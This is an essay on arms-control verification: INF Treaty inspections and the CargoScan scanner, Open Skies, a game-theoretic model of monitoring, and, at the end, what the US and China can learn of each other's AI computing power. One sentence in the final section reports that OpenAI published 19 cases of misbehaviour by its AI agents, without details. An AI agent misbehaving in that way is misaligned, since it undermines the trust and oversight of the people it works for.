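| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
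|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 459 | 275 |

The Americans made more baseline and closeout inspections because the Soviet Union had declared far more sites. Both sides used their full quota of short-notice inspections up to June 1994. When inspections ended in 2001, the State Department's International Information Programs office put the final totals at 540 for the United States and 311 for the other parties. If both sources counted the same way, the Americans used almost all of the 80 short-notice inspections they had left, while Russia and its partners used fewer than half of theirs. Russia's shortage of money in the 1990s may explain much of this difference. Russia may also have felt less need to inspect a country whose weapons programmes it could follow in the press.

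### The scanner at the factory gate

The negotiators put permanent inspectors at one factory in each country. Up to 30 Americans lived outside the Votkinsk plant, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both teams could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but could not enter the plants. The United States had wanted to monitor Votkinsk because of the SS-25 and accepted inspectors at Magna in return. Magna no longer made Pershing II motors, so the Soviet team had much less to check than the American team.

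At Votkinsk the Americans had to confirm that no SS-20s were leaving the factory, but without learning the details of the SS-25s that were. Opening every canister would have ruled out SS-20s but exposed the Soviet Union's newest intercontinental missile to American engineers. In late 1983 the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, to study ways of monitoring factory gates, and Sandia later built a full-scale test site.

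The two missiles had similar first stages, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The chosen method relied on this small difference. Inspectors first measured and weighed a railway wagon to see whether it could hold a banned missile. If it could, they pulled the wagon through an X-ray machine called CargoScan and imaged the part that showed the length and diameter of the second stage. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart from the image, and the agreed limits on its size kept most of the SS-25 out of view. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have its end opened to look inside.

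These eight openings would have been a weak check by themselves. Suppose 80 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a hidden SS-20. Eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If five were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 42 per cent. The scanner was more valuable because inspectors could use it on every missile. The openings guarded against mistakes or tricks that might produce a false reading.

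Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the idea of using imaging devices. Coe and Vaynman emphasise the American engineers, who had to explain the technology to the Soviet negotiators. The official American history, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, states that Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed letting inspectors use them. Both accounts may be right, since the Soviet side could have suggested imaging and left the Americans to build the machine.

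CargoScan also caused the most serious dispute of the inspections. Twenty months after the Americans arrived in Votkinsk, the two sides still had not agreed that it was ready for use. Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March 1990 the American commander asked to scan a missile leaving the plant, and the Soviet side refused. The wagon carrying it stood in an American building under constant watch for more than a week.

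On 9 March Soviet officials announced that they would move the wagon out of the plant. The Americans photographed it and used their right to have the canister opened, but two more wagons left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and Soviet and American experts spent five days at the plant agreeing on new procedures. The scanner was operating by the end of the month. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed, so they evidently still wanted to keep even small details of the SS-25 secret.

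The United States ended its participation in the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. The treaty's inspection rights had ended eighteen years earlier. American inspectors had stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. START gave Russia a similar right to monitor an American plant, but the Arms Control Association reported in 2001 that Russia had not used it.

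### The limits of Soviet military openness

Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, let Soviet newspapers criticise the armed forces and let foreigners visit some of their bases. Tsypkin (1990), in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, argued that the policy was genuine but had narrow limits. He thought secrecy had begun to hold back the Soviet economy and that Gorbachev's government had good reason to relax it. But the generals wanted only as much openness as arms control treaties required.

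In October 1989 Shevardnadze admitted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites had found it in 1983, and the Soviet government had insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. Tsypkin noted that civilians had made all such admissions and that military leaders had avoided the subject or argued against them.

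The Soviet defence budget was also only partly disclosed. Reagan challenged the Soviet Union in 1987 to publish an accurate one, and in May 1989 Gorbachev gave a figure of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the old official total. Tsypkin found that it still left out military training for young people and reserve officers, and probably the shelters and command posts built for the leadership in a nuclear war. The Ministry of Defence also left civilian employees in East Germany out of its troop count on the grounds that they had no military training, but it turned out that all of them were required to train. Western and Eastern negotiators had argued over similar categories of people in Vienna in the 1970s.

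Soviet institutions gave citizens little power to correct such figures. A new press law had abolished censorship before publication, but the General Staff kept a censorship department that could punish newspapers for revealing military secrets, which no law defined. The new parliamentary committee on defence consisted mainly of defence industry managers, senior officers and party officials. Tsypkin concluded that the United States could not be certain of Soviet compliance until the Soviet public gained the right to know about military matters.

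This judgment was too pessimistic about the SS-20, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed, but more accurate about things they had no right to see. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that the Soviet Union had given it SS-23 missiles. The INF Treaty covered this type, but the Soviet Union had left these missiles out of its declaration. Moscow maintained that it had transferred them before signing and no longer owned them.

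The Soviet Union had also run an enormous biological weapons programme in violation of a 1972 treaty that provided for no inspections. Western governments learned how large it was only after a scientist defected in 1989. Washington still opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons, according to a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman cite.

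The United States retreated on chemical weapons as well. Shevardnadze accepted compulsory challenge inspections in August 1987, which removed the main Soviet objection to Reagan's proposal. In 1991 the United States and three allies proposed weaker rules that gave the host more time and control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, allows challenge inspections of any site but gives the host a right to "managed access", under which it may cover equipment, switch off computers and let inspectors see only rooms they select at random. The host must still try to show them by other means that it is complying.

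### The Open Skies Treaty

In May 1989 President George Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other from the air, and extended it to their allies. At the first negotiations, in 1990, the Soviet delegation wanted to close parts of its territory, use its own aircraft for the flights and restrict what the sensors could record. The talks made little progress until after a failed coup weakened the Soviet military leadership in August 1991. Twenty-five states signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up. It did not enter into force until 1 January 2002, because Russia and Belarus took nine years to ratify it.

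The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over any part of one another's territory. A host could restrict a flight for safety, but not to protect secrets. Each country had to accept a set number of flights a year, up to 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival. After its team landed, it submitted a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. This left the host time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to move a large force.

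Officials from the host country travelled on every flight and could examine the aircraft and its sensors beforehand. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft. The treaty limited cameras to showing details no smaller than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and set coarser limits for infrared sensors and radar. All members could buy copies of the photographs from any flight, so a country without satellites could obtain the same aerial photographs as the United States.

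By 1992 Washington and Moscow both had satellites that could take much sharper pictures than the Open Skies flights would. The flights therefore offered the two countries far less new information than Eisenhower's plan would have given the Americans in 1955, and they carried less risk for Russia. The United States still used them more, flying 196 missions over Russia between 2002 and 2016, while Russia flew 71 over the United States.

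The two governments later disagreed about restrictions on the flights. Russia limited their length over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept them away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. In September 2019 it refused to allow a flight over a large military exercise. The United States also imposed restrictions, including a limit on flights over Hawaii.

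President Donald Trump's administration gave notice in May 2020 that the United States would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited the Russian restrictions, but also complained that Russia appeared to be using the photographs to plan missile strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Soviet officials had made a similar complaint about American commanders in 1957.

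Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures of its territory to Washington and to keep letting it fly over American bases in Europe. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left the treaty on 18 December 2021.

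## How scholars explain the record

Coe and Vaynman base their general explanation of failed arms control on the danger that monitoring can help a rival choose targets, which both Moscow and Washington had raised. They began by asking why most rivals arm when they could, in principle, save the cost by agreeing at once on the settlement that arming would eventually produce. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by letting the other side monitor it. Coe and Vaynman wanted to know why states so rarely allow this.

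### The players and their choices

Their model is a game between two states, A and B, in a dispute over something such as territory or influence. In the basic version, only B can arm, and A can monitor B and respond. At the start of each round, A either acts against B or offers to divide what is in dispute. Acting can mean an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a military build-up of A's own. Each of these is costly and ends the game.

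If A makes an offer, B first decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors, allowing flights or handing over data. B then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, the result is also conflict. If B accepts, it takes its share for that round and decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm.

Everyone learns immediately if an attempt succeeds, because B wants A to know about its new strength and offer more. If the attempt fails, A may not find out that B tried, but is more likely to if B is open. A never receives a false alarm, such as an earthquake that looks like a nuclear test. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to keep, because A might punish B when B had done nothing wrong.

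Being open can hurt B in a war, since inspectors and cameras may also reveal its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman therefore assume that B's openness never makes a war go worse for A or better for B.

Without an agreement, both states know that B will try to arm whenever it can, so B has no secret about its arming to protect. It still stays closed because, if it opened, A would learn how to fight it more effectively and would then either attack or offer it less. Khrushchev similarly boasted about his missiles while hiding their bases.

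### A deal without inspectors

In a closed deal, B promises not to arm, and A promises B a better share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, both return to behaving as they would with no deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ][1/(1 − δ) − *VA* − *VB*] ≥ −*k* + δλ[*Wn* − *VB*].

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is how much a state values the next round compared with the present one, and is less than 1.
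- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has failed.
- *k* is what an attempt costs B.
- *VA* and *VB* are what A and B can expect if they have no deal.
- *Wn* is what B can expect from a war once it is newly armed.
- 1/(1 − δ) is the value of everything in dispute over all future rounds, if one round's worth is 1.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the gain it expects from an attempt minus the cost. On the left, the second pair of square brackets contains the surplus, the amount the two states together save by having a deal. A can promise B up to all of this surplus. The first pair contains the chance that B loses the surplus, either because its attempt succeeds and everyone sees it or because the attempt fails and A detects it.

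Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and *k* = 0.2. Everything in dispute is then worth 10. A war would destroy 2 of this, leaving 5 for A and 3 for an unarmed, closed B. A newly armed B could expect 6.

Without a deal, B could get 3 by fighting. It does slightly better by accepting nothing for the time being and trying to arm in every round:

*VB* = (−*k* + δλ*Wn*) / (1 − δ(1 − λ)) = (−0.2 + 1.08) / 0.28 ≈ 3.143.

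The attempts cost B about 0.714 in total, which leaves 9.286 for the two states to share, and A gets the remaining 6.143. This is more than the 5 it would get from war, so in this example A tolerates B's arming. A deal would save the 0.714, and the condition becomes

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 0.714 ≥ 0.314.

It holds if τ is at least about 0.36, so A has to detect slightly more than one in three failed attempts. The table shows how this threshold changes when one number in the example varies and the others stay fixed.

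| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| A newly armed B expects 7 from war instead of 6 | 0.49 |
| An attempt costs 0.15 instead of 0.2 | 0.61 |
| An attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.70 |

A needs to watch B more closely when the weapon is more powerful or quicker to build. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Cheap weapons are also hard to limit in this example, because preventing their production saves little, which leaves A with little to offer B for complying.

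### When inspection makes a deal impossible

If one state cannot detect enough violations by itself, the other can make detection more likely by opening up. But the first state may then be tempted to exploit what its inspectors learn.

In the example, B could always expel the inspectors and try to arm. Measured from the next round, that option is worth −0.2/0.9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3.143, or about 3.49, to B. A deal has to give B at least that much out of 10, which leaves A with at most 6.51. If access to B's territory raises what A expects from war above 6.51, A would rather fight than keep the deal. B can foresee this, so it does not let the inspectors in.

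A smaller military advantage for A can help the deal. If access raises A's expected value from war to 6.4 and lowers B's to 2, A can credibly threaten to punish cheating with war, and the chance of detection needed falls to about 0.20. B's vulnerability makes its promise not to arm more believable, but once A's expected value from war passes the limit of 6.51, A's promise not to attack becomes worthless.

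Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors learned nothing useful for war, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that rounds are short enough for A to respond before B has got far. If the chance of success in the example were 0.4 per round, even certain detection would not be enough, because B could gain too much before A could react. Inspection alone therefore cannot make a deal possible when a state can build a weapon faster than its rival can respond.

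The harm that inspectors do depends partly on what they have to check. Factories that make nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check them without visiting many other sites. Turning that material into bombs is a small activity that could happen at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. To check for it, inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would see whatever else was there.

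The danger from inspection also depends on the country. A state with a free press, whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms, has already published much of what inspectors would see. A closed state whose army runs those sites may reveal the condition of its other forces, its economy or disputes within its government. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect two open rivals to reach agreements more easily than two closed ones, but leave testing this to later research. In a second version of the model, in which both states can arm, they find that no deal is possible if inspection is too dangerous for one state, even if the other is willing to admit inspectors.

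### How well the model fits

Some of the best evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman rely on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, and Iraq mainly obstructed visits to that office and to his palaces. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to contact plotters against him. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and it contributed to their decision to invade in 2003.

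The model also fits the main agreements of the Cold War. Satellites were good enough to count missile silos for SALT I, and the scanner at Votkinsk let the Americans look for banned missiles without learning much about permitted ones. It explains the test ban talks less well. Four more inspections a year would have revealed little about Soviet defences, yet the two governments could not agree on them.

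Coe and Vaynman also have difficulty measuring the danger from inspection separately from whether the states reached an agreement. Their evidence that Soviet leaders had come to think inspections fairly harmless comes from memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, but leaders who wanted an agreement for other reasons also had cause to say so.

The 1972 ban on biological weapons shows another limitation. In a 1976 statement quoted by SIPRI, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledged that the ban was hard to verify, especially in relatively closed societies. It considered the treaty worthwhile anyway because the weapons were of doubtful use and would not affect the nuclear balance. In the model's terms, the Americans accepted poor monitoring because they thought there was little temptation to cheat. The Soviet Union then cheated on an enormous scale. The model can explain why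 Washington signed, but the treaty's success depended on whether Washington had judged Soviet motives correctly.

### Proposals made to be refused

A simpler explanation for many failures is that one side wanted its own proposal to fail. Coe and Vaynman accept that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and leave Washington with what one analyst called the "moral high ground".

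In SIPRI's 1985 study of verification, the physicist Allan Krass reported how often each side had asked for inspection in past proposals. He took the count from another researcher's compilation and defined intrusive monitoring broadly, with on-site inspection as the main example.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Verification proposals | 22 | 9 |
| Proposals that included intrusive monitoring | 20 | 6 |
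| Share | 91% | 67% |

The two countries also jointly made four proposals that included intrusive monitoring. Krass used the count to refute American officials who said the Soviet Union had never been willing to discuss on-site inspection. He found no significant change in how often either side proposed it between 1960 and 1980.

The difference between the two percentages is weak evidence, because the Soviet Union made only nine proposals. A random division of the 31 proposals between the countries would give the Soviet Union six or fewer intrusive ones about 13 per cent of the time. The difference in the total number of proposals is stronger evidence, since the United States made more than twice as many.

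The count also gives a serious offer the same weight as an empty one. Krass pointed out that some of the Soviet proposals belonged to plans for general and complete disarmament, which had no chance of being accepted. He also doubted that Americans would have welcomed inspectors. A senator suggested that the United States was probably unwilling to have communists in its defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

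American insincerity helps explain why Nixon tied a ban on multiple warheads to on-site inspection, and why Washington retreated in 1987 when Gorbachev began to agree. It does not explain the test ban talks, in which the United States reduced its demand from twenty inspections a year to seven and, SIPRI reports, was privately prepared to accept six. If the United States had wanted the Soviets to refuse, it would have had no reason to keep moving towards the Soviet figure.

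This explanation is also partly compatible with Coe and Vaynman's. An American official who wanted the Soviets to refuse inspection could count on them to do so only because inspection was more dangerous for them than for the United States.

### Opposition at home

Many earlier writers, including Krass, thought domestic politics was the most serious obstacle to arms control. Krass described how opponents of an agreement could use verification as a respectable objection. The Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Other analysts made a strong case that such a ban would be highly verifiable, and one study concluded that many of the officials involved opposed any such agreement.

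The weapons laboratories also had their own interest in nuclear testing. A scientist from the Livermore laboratory published an argument against a complete test ban that did not mention verification. His objections were military and technical, and they applied even if a ban could be verified. According to SIPRI, the laboratories' directors helped change President Carter's mind about a complete ban in the late 1970s.

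Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opposition mattered mainly because inspections were dangerous. American sceptics wanted very thorough monitoring, and if inspections had been harmless, both governments could have accepted enough of them to satisfy even the most suspicious senators.

The history of two treaties on underground nuclear explosions partly supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting the size of these explosions in 1974 and 1976. An American physicist who helped negotiate the 1976 treaty's verification rules said that no other treaty had such detailed scientific provisions, but the Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, after negotiators had strengthened the verification. Better monitoring did eventually win over the sceptics, but only when the Cold War was nearly over and senators had other reasons to be less suspicious.

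The Livermore scientist's argument is harder for Coe and Vaynman to answer, because no inspection could have satisfied him. Their model treats arming purely as a cost that both states would be glad to avoid, but for a weapons laboratory that spending is income. Evangelista's explanation, that Washington did not want a treaty, also fits the 1955 talks better than the danger of inspection does.

### What governments wanted from arms control

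Weisiger, a political scientist, argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) that one has to ask why adversaries negotiate at all before working out how to monitor their agreements.

The political scientist John Maurer describes three aims in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018): to disarm, to make the military balance more stable, and to gain an advantage. He argues that Nixon's government combined them in the treaty on missile defences. Cameron adds in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the two superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance over other countries. These accounts help to explain why governments chose particular agreements at particular times, which the model does little to explain. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so the wish for an advantage cannot by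 itself rule out a deal. Their argument holds only if the weaker side can get something in return. The freeze that Washington proposed in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead and offered Moscow little in return.

The British-American strategist Colin Gray went further in his 1992 book *House of Cards*, arguing that arms control must fail. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, has restated this view, arguing that a hostile government will not give up weapons it considers essential to its aims, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations going.

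In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a hostile state complies if monitoring is good enough, because it expects to be caught cheating. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s support both arguments. Britain, the United States, Japan and other powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction. The limits restrained spending on such ships for more than a decade, but Japan openly abandoned them after its politics changed. Monitoring could have detected secret cheating, but it could not stop Japan from leaving.

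### Russian tradition and ideology

Some explanations of Soviet behaviour rely on history and ideology. The Russian state had controlled information for centuries before 1917, and Soviet officials regarded foreign capitalist governments as enemies. Semyonov referred to this tradition when he joked about repealing four hundred years of Russian history.

Coe and Vaynman think Soviet leaders were weighing risks. The Soviet Union described the problem in similar terms in a disarmament plan it submitted to the United Nations in 1959. It acknowledged that foreign inspectors would need access to military sites, but warned that until disarmament was complete, others might use what the inspectors learned to harm a country's security. It therefore proposed that inspection increase as states disarmed.

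Soviet negotiators also became more flexible before Gorbachev came to power. By 1980, in talks on a complete test ban, they had agreed that a country could request an inspection of a suspicious event and that the host had to give reasons if it refused. They later accepted the permanent presence of inspectors while states destroyed their chemical weapons. These changes are hard to explain by a fixed tradition of secrecy.

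Open societies have refused inspection for similar reasons. Between the two world wars, France wanted inspectors to check limits on armies and air forces, and Britain resisted. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if France saw how weak Britain was, it would stop relying on the British promise to help defend it against Germany. Marshal Akhromeyev raised a very similar objection in 1986, that foreigners would see the poor state of Soviet divisions. The Americans worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Britain and the United States had a free press, but it had not revealed everything their governments wanted to hide.

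Tradition is more useful for explaining secrecy that did not protect the Soviet Union, such as withholding the number of launchers when the United States had already counted them by satellite, or selling false maps decades after foreign satellites had begun photographing the country. These practices helped the army and police keep control of information at home, and officials had probably also grown used to them.

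### Whether openness reveals intentions

The danger of inspection depends partly on what a government's rival intends. If the government were certain that its rival would never attack, it could let in the rival's inspectors without much worry. Scholars disagree about whether an open society can give its rivals that certainty.

Kydd, a political scientist, argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that a foreign government can often learn whether a democracy wants conquest or only security by following the public debate among its politicians, officials and journalists. He concluded that countries that want only security should therefore be able to recognise each other, and that wars usually happen because at least one side really is aggressive. A closed state can still reassure others, but only by doing things that would require an aggressive state to give up too much, such as showing restraint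 towards weak neighbours or making large arms reductions.

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord found in a 1999 article, "The Surprising Logic of Transparency", that openness often made international crises worse. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises their study of seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. The effect of openness before the First World War, however, was unclear.

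One of their cases is the 1967 crisis between Israel and Egypt. Israeli newspapers focused on the more aggressive statements by Israeli leaders and also reported that the public was divided about how to respond. Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president, could find support in these reports for whatever he already believed. He concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, and war followed. In 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. The two governments avoided war partly because their leaders kept talking in secret and partly because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

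Fluck and McCarthy (2016), in *The Concept of Transparency in International Relations*, object to how Finel and Lord measured openness. Finel and Lord counted such things as the amount of political debate and how often governments released data, and deliberately left out whether anyone understood the information. Fluck and McCarthy think this measures only the flow of information, not transparency, because most people would not call something transparent if observers could not understand it. The criticism narrows what Finel and Lord showed, but a foreign leader in a crisis, like Nasser, still has to act on a flood of reports before anyone has time to interpret them properly.

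Kydd's argument is stronger for long negotiations, in which governments have years to study each other. From 1967 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had an institute devoted to the United States. Soviet leaders still worried about an American first strike, and public sources gave them some reason to. They could read generals' testimony about bombing the Soviet Union as well as presidents' speeches about peace. In 1960 they could read senators' warnings that the United States was falling behind, while Eisenhower insisted that it was not. A suspicious reader could choose which of these statements to believe, as Finel and Lord would expect.

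The American government also kept some of its intentions secret. Dulles and Radford opposed a nuclear ban in a closed meeting in 1955, and the public could not read the minutes for decades. American openness let Moscow count bombers much more reliably than it let Moscow judge what Eisenhower's advisers wanted.

The end of the Cold War fits Kydd's view of how a closed state can reassure others. In a later article, *Trust, Reassurance and Cooperation* (2000), he interpreted Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals of this kind. The INF Treaty's unequal reductions and inspections reassured many Western leaders well before outsiders could follow Soviet politics in the way Kydd says they can follow politics in democracies.

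Lord continued to believe that openness does more good than harm. She wrote in 2001 that it makes governments more accountable and may prevent some conflicts. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency* describes a later book in which she warned that information about military capabilities can expose a state's weakness and encourage a stronger state to attack.

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that states cannot read each other's intentions with confidence, because neither a country's political system nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. Kydd was one of four scholars who replied to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). If Rosato is right, governments have to rely on monitoring each other's weapons rather than on judgments of each other's aims. They also have more reason to fear inspectors, since they cannot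 know how the other side will use what it learns.

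## What the United States and China can see of each other's computing power

Governments that doubt each other's intentions can still try to count each other's capabilities. In artificial intelligence (AI), the easiest capability to count is compute, the computing power in chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. Developers train a model by feeding it text and other data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them onto a few disks, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in buildings that can draw as much power as a small city.

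An agreement to limit AI training might therefore limit hardware, just as SALT I limited missile silos because satellites could not reliably count missiles. The comparison is imperfect because a silo had one use, while the same chips can train a prohibited model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A count of chips therefore shows only how much training a country could do.

The table compares what outsiders can learn about each country, from the making of the chips to the finished models.

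| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Nvidia discloses much about its sales; most other designers disclose less | Analysts estimate output from company reports and the supply of memory chips |
| Chip holdings | Company filings show spending and suppliers; no official national total | An official total of computing speed; smuggled and rented chips are uncertain |
| Data centres | Permits, company statements and satellite photographs | Satellite photographs, tenders and local government notices, with many sites missing |
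| Training runs | Leading companies publish little | Some developers publish detailed papers, which outsiders can only partly check |
| Finished models | Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret and some models unreleased | Leading developers publish the weights of many models |

### American filings, permits and rooftops

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic named its main suppliers and the four companies whose chips it uses. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. An amendment two weeks later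 put its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The exhibits also gave the interest rate on notes from the chipmaker Broadcom, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic had to tell investors about its spending for much the same reason that American officers in the 1950s had to tell Congress what they planned to buy.

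A foreign analyst would still have to guess how many chips the money bought. If, for illustration, Anthropic paid $2 an hour for computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, then $5.6 billion would have kept about 1.3 million of them running all quarter, or about 850,000 at $3 an hour. Analysts face a similar problem with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, converts OpenAI's annual power figures into chips by assuming that the company received the same mix that Nvidia sold that year.

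Data centres are easier to study because they are large and American local governments publish permits for them. A data centre usually needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, which lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI combines these documents with satellite photographs, in which its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate how much power the chips consume from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They expect a typical estimate of the chips' power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times in five.

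The method works less well on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Announcements and permits can also mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such documents with photographs of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies between the announcements and the activity on the ground. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its survey, mostly of American sites, covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

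American companies also publish some information about how their models behave. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Fortune. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A reader in Beijing could therefore learn METR's conclusion but little about how METR reached it.

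### What Washington may not know about American compute

The United States publishes no single national figure for AI computing power because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Almost 4 million of these come from chips of its own design, but the true figure could be from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The difference between those two bounds, 1.4 million, is about half of one study's estimate of all the computing power available to China.

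The owner of a chip is often not its user. Companies such as Amazon and Oracle rent computing power to others and often keep the arrangements secret. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst who wrote ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in spring 2026, asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, no company was known to give the figure to the public or to the US government.

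American intelligence agencies may have better numbers, as Zakaria hoped. If they do not, Washington would have to collect information from private companies before it could fully declare American compute. During the Cold War, the American government owned the missiles it declared and already knew how many it had. Since 19 November 2026, the government has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The licence applications should give officials more information about rented chips.

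### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for AI computing power. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) quotes a vice minister of industry as saying the country had 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the total had risen to 2,185 exaflops by the end of June and that the ministry plans to reach 9,800 by 2030.

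CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, added that more than 80 per cent of the March total was in eight national hubs. A state platform for monitoring and allocating computing power had connected about 73 per cent of the total. If the platform works as described, Beijing may know more about its own AI compute than Washington knows about America's.

Totals for China's computing power are hard to compare over time. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), China had 90 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2024. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* puts the figure at 788 exaflops six months later. Chinese companies could hardly have installed that many chips in half a year, so the government probably changed its unit. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, notes that an official target for 2025 was in 32-bit arithmetic, while the later figures are in 16-bit arithmetic,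 which AI chips perform many times faster. Western analysts had similar trouble when Soviet economists announced percentages of totals they had not published.

The same confusion produced a claim that China had 6,000 times more computing power than foreigners thought. The Star's article compares the 1,882 exaflops with China's share of the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that uses more demanding arithmetic. By that standard, the Chinese figure would be about 120 to 230 exaflops. The ranking also undercounts China because China stopped submitting its most advanced machines. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, attributed this to political tension and American export controls.

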